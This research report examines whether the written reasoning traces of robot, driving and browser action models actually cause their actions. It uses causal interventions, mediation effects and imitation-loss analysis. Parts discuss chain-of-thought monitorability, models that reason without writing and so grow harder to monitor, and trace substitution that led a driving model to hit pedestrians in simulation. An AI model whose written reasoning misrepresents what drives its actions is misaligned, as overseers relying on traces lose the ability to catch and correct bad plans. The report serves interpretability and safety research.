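# Whether the Written Reasoning of Trained Action Models Causes Their Actions

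## Action models that write out reasoning before they act

An action model is a trained neural network that outputs actions, such as a motor command for a robot arm, a path for a car, a click on a web page, a tool call, or a move in a game. Over the past few years, developers have trained many of these models to write a short passage of text before acting. This text is called the *reasoning trace*, or trace. It usually describes the scene, identifies what matters in it, and ends with what to do next. The practice comes from language models, where writing out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") often raises accuracy on mathematics and logic problems.

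The reasoning a model writes before an action may not cause that action. The camera image that leads a model to write "pedestrian ahead, slow down" is still available when the model computes how hard to brake. A network can learn to do both tasks well without the text affecting the braking. Whether the text does affect it can differ from one trained model to another, and reading the text is not enough to find out.

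Whether written reasoning causes a model's actions matters because people want to use the reasoning traces. A monitor could read a trace and stop a bad plan before the vehicle moves, which NVIDIA's driving-model paper, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), gives as one of the advantages of written reasoning. An operator could also correct a trace. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zawalski and colleagues used human feedback to rewrite a robot's trace once per attempt, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. Developers also hope to use traces to find out why a model failed, or to grade the reasoning and train on the grades. If the text doesn't affect the action, correcting it does nothing and a diagnosis based on it examines the wrong thing. Text that does affect the action also creates a risk, because anyone who can write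 into the trace can influence what the model does.

### A robot, a car and a browser

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, built a vision-language-action model (VLA) of this kind for a robot arm. A VLA takes camera images and text and outputs robot or vehicle motion. Trinh and colleagues print the trace the model wrote for a simulated tabletop and the instruction "turn on the stove". According to the trace, the stove is right of centre, its knob needs turning and the arm is in position. The trace ends with "Turn the knob on the stove." The network then computes ten small arm movements in a single pass from the image, the instruction and the trace. Each movement is a set of seven numbers. Ten simulation steps later, the model takes a new picture, writes a new trace and computes ten more movements.

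NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which drives a car, also writes out its reasoning before it acts. Its input is the car's recent motion and two seconds of video from two forward cameras. At an all-way stop, its trace listed the stop sign and oncoming traffic as reasons to halt, included that a black SUV and a white pickup truck in the intersection had to go first, and ended with the car continuing straight. A separate decoder produces the path as 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, each set by an acceleration and a curvature.

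*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Microsoft models that operate a web browser. In its example, a user asks for a hotel room in New York from 24 to 28 November. The model receives up to three recent screenshots and the history of the task. It writes that the calendar is now visible and that it will click 24 November as the check-in date, then outputs a click at coordinates (482, 314). The browser updates, and the cycle repeats.

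### What reaches the action

Each of these models is a *policy*: a rule, here a trained network, that maps what the model observes to what it does. Let "observation" cover everything that comes in before the writing starts, including images, instruction and history. The policy then assigns a probability to every pair of trace and action, and the order of writing splits that probability into two factors (the vertical bar means "given"):

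P(action, trace | observation) = P(trace | observation) × P(action | trace, observation)

The first factor covers the writing and the second covers the acting. The equation is the product rule, which holds for any two random quantities in either order, so it does not show that the trace causes the action. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained driving and robot models at the carmaker Li Auto in both orders. Their "think-then-act" models write the trace first, so the trace can influence the action but does not necessarily do so. Their "decide-then-explain" models complete the action before they start writing the trace, so the trace cannot influence it.

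The reason is that the second factor, P(action | trace, observation), still conditions the action on the observation. Alpamayo-R1's path decoder uses the network's stored representations of the images, the car's motion and the trace. In DeepThinkVLA, the image, the instruction and the trace share one context window. Nothing in the architecture prevents training from producing a network whose action probabilities stay the same whatever text the trace contains. The factor would then reduce to P(action | observation), and the model would be bypassing its own reasoning.

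Developers mostly train such models by *imitation*: they collect recorded actions, with or without recorded reasoning, and adjust the network to make those recordings more probable. When the recordings include traces, the quantity to minimise for each example is

loss = − log P(recorded trace | observation) − log P(recorded action | recorded trace, observation)

NVIDIA trains Alpamayo-R1 on this sum in its supervised stage, using driving clips that people or other models have annotated with reasons. Microsoft trains the Fara1.5 models on both the thoughts and the actions of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, keeping only runs that pass automated checks for correctness, efficiency and asking the user's permission where necessary. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a paper on computer-use agents, uses the general term "filtered behaviour cloning" for imitating only successful runs. The loss rewards matching the words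 and the action in the training example, but has no term for whether the action depended on the words.

The main alternative is *outcome-based reinforcement learning*. The model writes its own trace and acts, and training makes whatever it produced in successful runs more likely. As *PRO-CUA* explains, only the action needs a reward, so the model no longer has to reproduce reference reasoning, and training reinforces any text that precedes a rewarded action. Yin and colleagues train first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning that rewards only task success. NVIDIA's reinforcement stage combines rewards for the quality of the path, a critic model's grade of the reasoning, and a rule-based match between the text and the motion.

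### Three policies that drive alike

Suppose a car should brake for obstacles, and its trace reads either "brake" or "road clear". In ordinary driving, "brake" appears exactly when there is an obstacle. Three policies could produce this behaviour.

M1 brakes when its trace reads "brake". Its causal structure is the chain observation → trace → action, so the trace is a *mediator*, a variable through which a cause has its effect.

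M2 brakes when the obstacle is in the camera image. The observation produces the trace and the action separately, and neither affects the other. This makes the trace a *by-product trace*, which agrees with the action only because both come from the observation.

Both the trace and the image affect M3's actions. When they agree, M3 does what they indicate. When they conflict, it follows the trace 30% of the time and the image 70%.

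M1, M2 and M3 are indistinguishable on a recorded drive, because the trace and the image never conflict. Overwriting the trace before the model computes its action, which this report calls *trace substitution*, reveals the difference. If the trace is changed to "road clear" while an obstacle stands in the lane, M1's braking rate falls by 100 percentage points to zero, M2's doesn't change, and M3's falls by 30 points to 70%.

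Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, had already drawn the same diagrams for language models, relating a prompt, its written steps and an answer. They called them causal chain, common cause and full connection, and added a fourth, isolation, for answers that respond to neither the steps nor changes in the prompt. They then tested which diagram fitted each model on each task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo added long numbers, it got 78.2% right with its own written steps and 76.4% after the researchers randomly replaced digits in those steps, a difference within noise. Adding a misleading hint to the prompt while leaving the steps unchanged cut accuracy to 22.8%. The model was therefore not getting its sums from the written steps. On school-level word problems, changing the digits in the steps cut the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, and the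 hint made no difference. The same model can therefore resemble M2 on one task and M1 on another, so any conclusion about a model has to specify the task.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in the CARLA simulator, both by comparing their traces with their actions and by overwriting the traces. ORION, which answers three sets of questions about the scene before it plans, did very well on the comparison. When its trace called for acceleration at low speed, its planned motion agreed 96.5% of the time. But a substituted braking trace had almost the same effect on the planned path when its words were scrambled, which suggests that ORION was not responding to their meaning. Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, matched its own traces less closely but did respond to their meaning. When a trace about a car ahead was inserted on an empty road, the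 model travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat that figure as an upper bound, because NVIDIA trained the model on real video and simulated images probably have less influence on it relative to the trace.

### Interventions and effects

Overwriting a trace is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable by hand while holding the other inputs fixed. In causal statistics, the do-operator distinguishes an intervention from ordinary conditioning. P(brake | trace = "brake") is how often the car brakes when the trace happens to read "brake". P(brake | do(trace = "brake")) is how often it would brake if somebody wrote "brake" into every trace, whatever the road looked like.

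With an obstacle in one frame out of ten, the first quantity is 100% for all three policies. The second is also 100% for M1, but it is 10% for M2, because the car still brakes only for real obstacles. For M3 it is 37%, which is the 10% of frames with an obstacle plus 30% of the remaining 90%. These differences would not show up in any amount of recorded driving in which trace and image always agree.

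The same idea splits the influence of the observation into the part that runs through the trace and the part that goes around it. Write B(scene, trace) for the probability of braking when the network receives that scene and that trace. Then:

- Total effect = B(obstacle, "brake") − B(clear road, "road clear"). The scene changes and the trace changes with it.
- Direct effect = B(obstacle, "road clear") − B(clear road, "road clear"). The scene changes while the trace stays as it was.
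- Indirect effect = B(clear road, "brake") − B(clear road, "road clear"). The scene stays, and the trace becomes the one that the obstacle would have produced.

| Policy | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect, through the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 100 points | 0 | 100 |
| M2 | 100 points | 100 | 0 |
| M3 | 100 points | 70 | 30 |

In medicine and psychology, researchers have to estimate direct and indirect effects under strong assumptions, because they can't observe a patient who has taken a drug but has the blood pressure they would have had without it. When a network's reasoning trace is plain text, researchers can test the equivalent case directly. They can give the network an image of an obstacle together with the trace from a clear road, then record the action it outputs.

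The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in the table, but they need not. A policy that brakes when either the image or the trace indicates an obstacle has direct, indirect and total effects of 100 points each. If the policy brakes only when both indicate an obstacle, its total effect is still 100 points, but its direct and indirect effects are both zero. A small indirect effect measured on a clear road is therefore weak evidence that the trace never affects the action.

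Trinh and colleagues found an asymmetry of this kind in DeepThinkVLA. They garbled the robot's instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Replacing the trace the model wrote from the garbled instruction with the one it would have written from the correct instruction raised success by 47.8 percentage points. When they left the instruction intact and garbled the trace instead, success fell by only 20.8 points. These results are only loosely comparable, because the wrong traces were produced differently in the two experiments, but they are consistent with a policy in which the trace has more influence when the instruction is unusable.

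### Plausible, correct, useful, faithful

People who call a trace good may mean any of four things, and a trace can have one without the others.

A trace is *plausible* if it reads like a sensible account of what to do, even if it is false. For example, "The light is green, proceed" is plausible even when the light is red. Nguyen and colleagues report that when ORION was within ten metres of a red light, only 54% of its traces that mentioned the light gave the correct colour.

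A trace is *correct* if what it states about the world is true. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used image-editing software to place a cyclist in the road in front of several driving models. One model, which they had trained with reinforcement learning to minimise path error, wrote that it should slow down and then planned a path that sped up, so its trace was correct about the road but did not reliably indicate what the car would do.

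Written reasoning is *useful* if including it in training or use improves task performance. The decide-then-explain models of Lin and colleagues outperformed models without reasoning text in driving and robot manipulation, even though they wrote each explanation after the action was fixed, too late to affect it. Learning to produce the explanations seems to have improved the network that also produces the actions.

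A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the action. On an empty suburban street in a simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. This indicates that the original traces, though false, were part of why the car got stuck.

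Faithful reasoning does not by itself improve performance. In Lin and colleagues' think-then-act models, replacing the trace with a wrong one cut the score on navigation decisions (F1, which combines precision and recall) from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the text clearly affected the decisions. Yet for the more capable base models, writing the reasoning before the action either made no difference or made driving and manipulation worse. Good scores also do not show that the reasoning was sound or that the model used it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for language models, which can reach a right answer through memory or loose association, and proposes faithfulness and validity of the steps as separate targets for evaluation.

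*Reasoning-action consistency* is the agreement between a trace's content and the model's action. It is a weaker property than faithfulness but often stands in for it because measuring it requires no intervention. M1, M2 and M3 would all score 100% on it in ordinary driving. Even an intervention can mislead if it measures only whether the action changed. When Nguyen and colleagues filled ORION's trace with the single word "depicts", repeated many times, the planned path shortened by nearly twice as much as under a genuine braking trace. The text's meaning did not cause that effect. The property to look for is therefore *causally valid reasoning*, in which the trace's content changes the action in the direction it describes.

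### How strict the definition should be

Foutter and colleagues give the most demanding version. They divide a driving trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "lane keeping" or "turn right", and they count a policy as mechanistically faithful only if each stage depends on nothing but the stage before it:

P(action, trace | observation) = P(description | observation) × P(justification | description) × P(decision | justification) × P(action | decision)

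Unlike in the earlier factorisation, the observation appears only in the first factor, so it reaches the action only through the trace. The definition can also be stated in terms of interventions. If someone overwrites any stage, the action must follow only from the new text and its consequences. For example, if someone changes the decision from lane keeping to turning right, the car must plan a right turn, and its view of a straight road must not be able to restore the old plan. M1 meets this standard, while M2 and M3 fail it equally under this definition.

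Hardly any real policy could pass this test. The words "turn right" do not give the width of the junction or the position of the kerb, so a car that planned its path from them alone would take every corner the same way. Even a car built like M1 needs the image to determine how hard to brake. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is strong, and add that verifying it requires controlled interventions on the policy's traces, which are generally impractical to optimise directly during training. They instead train with a critic model that checks five pairs of elements for consistency, such as scene against description and decision against path. They prove that a faithful policy would pass all five checks if the critic were perfect. They also state that a policy can pass them without being faithful, which M2 illustrates, since its words fit the scene and its braking fits its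 words.

Strict mediation is not obviously desirable either, because a policy that acts only on its text has no defence against a mistake in the text. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. M2 is the safest of the three when the trace is wrong, even though its trace explains nothing.

Practical use requires knowing how strongly the written reasoning affects the action. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) extends the earlier language-model diagrams to newer reasoning models. It concludes that real behaviour is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining, since a network that generates text from left to right always has access to every earlier token. The paper measures this mixture with a relative effect, which is the drop in accuracy after an intervention as a share of the largest possible drop. When the written steps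 of a multiplication were randomised, GPT-4 lost about 95% of its accuracy, which is close to M1. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 34%, close to M3, although that model also had a longer stretch of preliminary thinking that the researchers left untouched. Fu and colleagues' significance tests nevertheless put both models in the same class, the causal chain, which indicates that the written steps affect the answer but not how strongly.

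DeepThinkVLA falls in between. Restoring its correct trace while its instruction stayed garbled raised success by 47.8 points, a little over half of the loss from garbling. Success was still 38.0 points below that of undisturbed runs, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points.

How much the written reasoning affects the action also varies with the situation, although the 30% in M3 might suggest that it is fixed for a given model. Nguyen and colleagues put real obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and repeatedly wrote into its trace that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. Without the false text, the model stopped every time. With it, the model hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane.

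## What imitation training leaves undetermined

Imitation training can reach its lowest possible loss and still leave open whether a policy's trace has any effect on its actions. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The imitation loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded outputs.
2. Policies with different internal mechanisms can give those outputs the same probabilities on the training data.
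3. Nothing else in training selects the mechanism that runs through the trace.

If all three are true, a low loss does not ensure causally valid reasoning. The reasoning might still be causally valid, but a developer would need another reason to believe that it is.

The formula for the loss settles premise 1, since it has no term for how the network arrived at its outputs.

Premise 2 is an instance of a general limit on causal inference. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) separates questions about seeing (ordinary conditioning), doing (intervention) and imagining (what would have happened otherwise). It places supervised learning, which includes imitation, under seeing. The distinction is drawn there for an agent's environment, but it applies equally well to the inside of a policy. Whether a trace affects braking is a question about doing,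 and recordings alone generally can't settle such questions.

Premise 3 is the disputed one. It is too strong if taken literally, because the starting weights, architecture and optimiser all favour some mechanisms over others. But the argument requires only the weaker claim that none of them reliably favours a mechanism in which the trace causes the action.

### Imitating actions alone

Many recordings contain actions but no reasoning. A developer can still train a policy on them to write before it acts, by treating the trace as an unobserved intermediate step and summing over every trace the policy might have written:

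loss = − log Σ P(trace | observation) × P(recorded action | trace, observation)

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) sets up this objective for language models, with questions and answers in place of observations and actions. *PARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adds reasoning to pretrained robot models, writes a robot's action distribution in the same form but trains on labelled traces.

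Suppose the part of the policy that acts ignores the trace. Then P(action | trace, observation) is the same for every trace and can be written Q(action | observation). It moves outside the sum:

Σ P(trace | observation) × Q(action | observation) = Q(action | observation) × Σ P(trace | observation) = Q(action | observation)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to one. The loss is now −log Q(action | observation), which doesn't depend on the traces. Averaged over a large dataset, its lowest value is the entropy H(action | observation), which measures how unpredictable the recorded action is given the observation. The policy reaches that value when Q matches the real frequencies of the actions for each observation. A policy that uses its traces can't go lower, because summing over them also gives a single distribution of actions for each observation.

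So any distribution of traces is compatible with the optimum. The policy could describe the road, report the weather or print random letters. Training doesn't correct this, because changing the probabilities of the traces leaves the sum at Q. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network, is therefore zero for the choice of what to write. If the same weights also produce the action, the writing may still drift, but only as a side effect.

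The imitation objective also doesn't determine what the text means. A policy could write "road clear" whenever it sees an obstacle and brake whenever it reads "road clear". Its loss would be as low as M1's, and its trace would be a full mediator, but its reasoning would not be causally valid because the text moves the action in the opposite direction to what it states. Starting from a pretrained language model makes such a code unlikely, but the imitation loss does nothing more to prevent it.

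*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* avoids the problem of ignored traces by assuming a binary likelihood in its derivations, so that a piece of reasoning either yields the recorded answer or does not. Its basic gradient averages only over reasoning that yields the answer. This assumption is natural when the answer is the last line of the text, but not for a car whose path decoder also receives the camera images, because the text need not determine the path.

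### Imitating traces as well

With recorded traces, the loss is the sum of a trace term and an action term, as given earlier. The trace term keeps the writing close to the labels, so the policy can no longer print random letters, but this term doesn't involve the action. The action term has the trace in its context, but training evaluates it only on pairs of observation and trace that occur in the data.

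In the braking example, two scenes and two traces make four possible pairs, two of which occur in ordinary driving. The table gives the probability of braking for the three policies from the previous section, with M1 and M2 adjusted to give their chosen action a probability of 0.99 instead of 1.

| Scene | Trace | Occurs in the data | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | "brake" | yes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
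| Clear road | "road clear" | yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Obstacle | "road clear" | no | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Clear road | "brake" | no | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The action term depends only on the first two rows. In those rows, each policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.99, so its mean loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). Another million recorded frames of ordinary driving would add examples to the same two rows.

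Imitation fixes the total effect of the scene on braking, because measuring it only requires comparing the first two rows. Measuring the direct effect, which goes around the trace, requires the third row, and measuring the indirect effect, which goes through the trace, requires the fourth. Training therefore leaves undetermined how the total effect divides between the image and the text. A real network will still produce a definite action for an unseen pair, but that action depends on how the network generalises, which the loss doesn't constrain any further.

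The training loss would distinguish the three models if 5% of the training examples paired a conflicting trace with the action that the trace names. In one such example, the road is clear, the trace reads "brake", and the recorded car brakes. M1's mean loss would stay at 0.01 nats. M2 gives these recorded actions a probability of only 0.01, so its loss on each is −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, and its mean loss would rise to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 4.61, or about 0.24 nats. M3's would rise to about 0.07 nats.

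Ordinary recording rarely supplies such examples, because drivers don't brake on an empty road to match a caption. Conflicting traces are more likely to come from annotation errors, where the text is wrong but the driver still responds correctly to the road. If 5% of the examples contain such errors, the losses reverse. M1's loss rises to 0.24 while M2's stays at 0.01, so annotation errors make a policy more likely to learn to ignore its trace.

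### The most that reading the trace can gain

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Consider a network flexible enough to represent any relation between its inputs and the action. Without the trace, its best mean action loss is H(action | observation). With the trace, it is H(action | trace, observation). The difference is the most that training can gain from reading the trace, and it has a name, the conditional mutual information:

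I(action; trace | observation) = H(action | observation) − H(action | trace, observation)

It measures how much the trace helps predict the recorded action once the observation is known. If the observation determines the trace, the trace adds no information and the quantity is zero. The quantity is also zero if the observation determines the action, because then there is nothing left to predict. Both conditions hold for the braking example in ordinary driving.

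With the 5% of conflicting examples that M1 handles well, a policy that ignores the text can at best reduce its loss from 0.24 to 0.20 nats, by lowering its confidence from 0.99 to 0.95. A policy that reads the text removes the remaining loss, so the conditional mutual information is 0.20 nats. With the annotation errors, it is zero because the road still determines the action.

Robot data seem close to the zero case. Puthumanaillam and colleagues observe that an image and an instruction are often enough to predict what a trace usually contains, such as plans, object lists, directions of motion and subtask names. They call the result "a plausible shortcut" because a model can learn to write the text well while still predicting its actions from vision.

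The gain can be large when the observation does not show which action the demonstrator chose. If half the recorded drivers turn left at a fork and half turn right, with no route instruction, H(action | observation) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A trace that names the turn reduces this to zero. Training therefore strongly favors a network that uses the trace, although the trace label may be informative because it leaks the recorded action. The trained policy would in effect choose a direction while writing the trace and then follow what it wrote.

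A developer can estimate how much the traces help predict actions by training two action predictors on the same data, one with the recorded traces and one without, and comparing their losses on held-out examples. If the losses are equal, using the trace does not measurably help this kind of network imitate that dataset. If the loss is lower with traces, using them does help, though the trained policy might still use only one word of a long explanation.

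Holding the observation fixed is an important part of the condition. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes additional training that encourages a language model's written reasoning to keep as much information as possible about its output, which plain imitation does not do. This helps a monitor predict what the model will do. But M2's trace is a by-product and already predicts its braking perfectly, so a policy can meet that aim without its trace causing its actions. *CALR* (2026), which concerns models that reason in internal vectors, states the stronger requirement separately. When the part of the model that produces the answer also sees the question, disabling the reasoning while holding the question fixed must change the answer.

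### The same gap in older imitation learning

Researchers encountered the underlying problem in imitation learning before action models wrote any text. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on this view can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly but is useless on the road. A network trained with the dashboard masked out drives better despite having less information.

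They reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played. They also reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions. The policy with past positions predicted the demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.49 against 3.38.

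*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the version with previous actions the copycat problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the general symptom as a low open-loop loss with poor closed-loop performance. Open-loop evaluation scores single predictions on recorded data, while closed-loop evaluation lets the policy's own actions change its next observations.

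A by-product trace has the same origin as the dashboard error. Two inputs both predict the recorded action, and the loss doesn't determine which one the policy uses. But a policy that brakes for its own brake light fails as soon as it has to drive, whereas M2 drives well and its explanation just doesn't affect its actions. Closed-loop driving scores therefore reveal the dashboard error but not the by-product trace.

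In "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" (de Haan et al.), the correct policy relies on the true causes of the expert's action. A trace that an annotator writes after the drive is not one of those causes, because the driver would have braked even if the annotation had been different. By that standard the trace is a nuisance variable like the dashboard light, and M2 has learned the correct causal structure. A developer who wants M1 wants a policy that works differently from the driver it imitates, so a method that recovers the driver's true causes won't produce it. The trace may be a true cause when the demonstrator is itself a model that wrote before acting. For example, Microsoft trains Fara1.5 on thoughts from GPT-5.4, and those thoughts may have caused the recorded clicks.

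More data does not necessarily help. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove this for a related case in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They freeze a large robot model and train a small network to correct it, using moments when a human operator takes over. The small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the large model's action. If it also receives the large model's action as an input, it can cancel that action and predict the operator's whole movement from the camera images. They prove that this learning problem has exactly the same optimal loss as imitating the operator from scratch, and that the solutions to the two problems match one-to-one. The shortcut therefore solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes it.

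M2 is in the same position whenever the observation determines the trace. The remedy in the robot case was to withhold the large model's action from the correcting network, and success in simulation rose by 19 to 36 percentage points. For a reasoning policy, the corresponding step would be to hide the image from the part that acts, but words alone do not specify where the kerb is. Guo and colleagues review several known forms of causal confusion and call them "a standing hazard of imitation learning", since each has needed its own fix or resource-intensive online queries to an expert. They also note that some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and attribute the failures to differences between the recorded situations and those the policy creates. This dispute matters little for by-product traces, because M2's trace does not affect its actions even on the training data.

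### Decoders that ignore a latent variable

Imitating actions alone closely resembles a case in generative modelling. A variational autoencoder summarises each item of data in a set of hidden numbers, called latent variables, from which a decoder rebuilds the item. Sometimes the decoder learns to work without using them. The distribution of the latent variables given the item (the posterior) then equals their distribution before the item is observed (the prior), which researchers call *posterior collapse*.

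An action-only policy that ignores its trace meets this definition exactly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trace given the observation and the action is proportional to P(trace | observation) × Q(action | observation). The second factor is the same for every trace, so the posterior equals the prior, P(trace | observation), and the action gives no information about the trace beyond what the observation gives.

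*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Yixin Wang, 2023) proves that the posterior collapses if and only if the latent variables are non-identifiable, meaning roughly that different values of them make the data equally likely. Earlier work, the paper notes, often attributed collapse to neural networks or to the approximations used in training. If the result carries over to action models, a better optimiser won't by itself stop a model from ignoring its trace. Something in the model or the data has to make different traces predict different actions.

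Collapse can also sustain itself. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) studies models that use internal visual states to answer questions about images. It argues that for any solution that uses those states, a sufficiently expressive decoder can reach almost the same likelihood while ignoring them. Once the decoder stops responding to the states, the gradients that pass through them become weak or uninformative, and training loses the signal it would need to make the decoder use them again.

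Arithmetic on the braking example suggests that something similar can happen to a policy trained on recorded traces. When the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the score for that action has size 0.5. At a probability of 0.99, it has size 0.01. If the network learns to brake from the image first, the training signal for learning anything from the text is therefore fifty times weaker. Many developers start from a policy that can already choose actions from images. Yin and colleagues, for example, built DeepThinkVLA on the public weights of π0-FAST, a robot policy that maps images and instructions to actions without written reasoning.

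Collapse is easier to detect in an autoencoder, where the collapsed latent variable carries no information about the data and researchers can see this by inspecting it. When a model is trained on recorded traces, the trace term of the loss keeps the text fluent and relevant even if the action never depends on it, so researchers cannot detect the problem from the text alone.

### Tasks too hard to do without writing

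The best objection to premise 3 is that some tasks require the model to use its written steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues this for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all leading AI systems. A transformer processes each token, a word or part of a word, through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards within that stack. A result from an upper layer can reach the lower layers again only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back.

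If a 40-layer network answers at once, a chain of dependent computations can pass through at most 40 layers. If it first writes 200 tokens, the chain can pass through about 8,000. When a task needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, a policy that ignores its trace can't do the task or reach a low loss. M2 is then no longer a possible solution, and the bound from conditional mutual information no longer describes what training rewards. Even if the observation determines the right action in principle, the network can't compute that action in a single pass and needs the trace to do so.

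This argument largely holds for mathematics and long planning. It fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo depended on its written steps for word problems but not for adding numbers. A similar argument applies to action models. A browser agent that sees only its last few screenshots may depend on its earlier notes for a price it saw ten pages ago.

But many control tasks, such as braking for a pedestrian, don't need written steps. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, Yin and colleagues list a 94.2% success rate for π0, which moves the arm without writing anything, and 97.0% for DeepThinkVLA. So for the great majority of these tasks, a model could choose its actions without using the text it writes.

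A policy may also do better with a trace than without one even if the trace's content makes no difference. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, discusses experiments that replaced the written steps with filler such as rows of dots. It argues that extra tokens help whatever their content, because each adds computational depth by giving the model another pass through its layers. On Korbak and colleagues' account, that explanation can't be quite right for fixed filler, because a dot that would have been there anyway carries no result back to the lower layers. It still gives the model more room to compute in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain of serial computation.

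Even when the content of a trace affects a model's actions, it may not do so in the way a reader would expect. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use words with private meanings, though they think pretraining on human language makes this unlikely by default. They also accept that other relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. A trace can therefore be necessary for only part of a decision. A delivery robot might need to write out the order of its stops but choose its path around a chair entirely from vision, even though its trace explains both. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), on how task difficulty shapes the causal role of written reasoning, describes work by Dutta and colleagues in which language models ran a shortcut and the step-by-step procedure in parallel, with the two converging in later layers. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions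 that tests based on difficulty can show that a model relies on its text without showing that it relies on nothing else.

The difficulty at which models need to write out their reasoning is also rising. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reasoning without a written chain improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same trend. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it. So even if today's policy has to use its trace to do a task, its successor may not.

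### Whether reading the trace is simpler

Another objection is that M2 is possible but training would not find it. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first, and acting on a plan looks simpler than acting on a picture. Yin and colleagues give this as a reason for their design. They argue that an instruction such as "tidy the table" is compatible with many movements, and that a trace naming the next step makes the problem well specified. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that an intermediate variable is useful in language models when the direct mapping is harder to model than the two steps that replace it.

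For some actions this is probably right. If a game-playing model ends its trace with the name of a move and must then output that move, copying the name is one of the easiest things a language model can learn. Such a policy would probably behave like M1 without special training. The recorded trace is also complete and clean during training, which makes the policy more likely to rely on it.

The comparison is less clear for a car or a robot arm. The network must detect the pedestrian in the image before it can write "pedestrian ahead, brake". The part that acts can then use the same internal features with little extra computation, and those features include the distance and speed that the sentence leaves out. Both M1 and M2 have to recognise the obstacle, but M1 must also learn to use its own written description of it. If the developer starts from a policy that already acts from images, the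 simplest change to the network is to keep the existing route from image to action and train the network to write as well.

Yin and colleagues trained one version of their model by imitation alone, with reasoning traces, and tested it after changing how the simulated robot's movements played out. Contrary to their expectation, its success rate fell by 32.0 percentage points, about the same as the 31.6-point fall for π0-FAST, which writes no reasoning. They conclude that reasoning learned by imitation plays no part in adapting to the change. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the policy might have read a trace that contained nothing useful about the altered dynamics. But the result does count against the idea that learning to act from a plan gave the policy a simpler and more general skill, since such a skill would probably have made its loss smaller than π0-FAST's.

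### When imitation does produce dependence

Imitation can still produce a policy that uses its reasoning, but a low loss does not guarantee it, because M1 and M2 have equally low losses. The think-then-act models of Lin and colleagues had plainly learned to use their written reasoning, since their navigation decisions collapsed when they received wrong traces.

Two similarly trained models can also respond differently to conflicting reasoning. In experiments by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, a robot policy with a 2-billion-parameter language component, trained only on matching traces, barely reacted to conflicting ones, while another with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning component already gave distinct actions for them. The two policies differ in architecture as well as size, and the larger one also learned to predict future camera frames along with its actions, so the comparison can't establish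 which difference was responsible.

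## Checking where the reasoning labels came from

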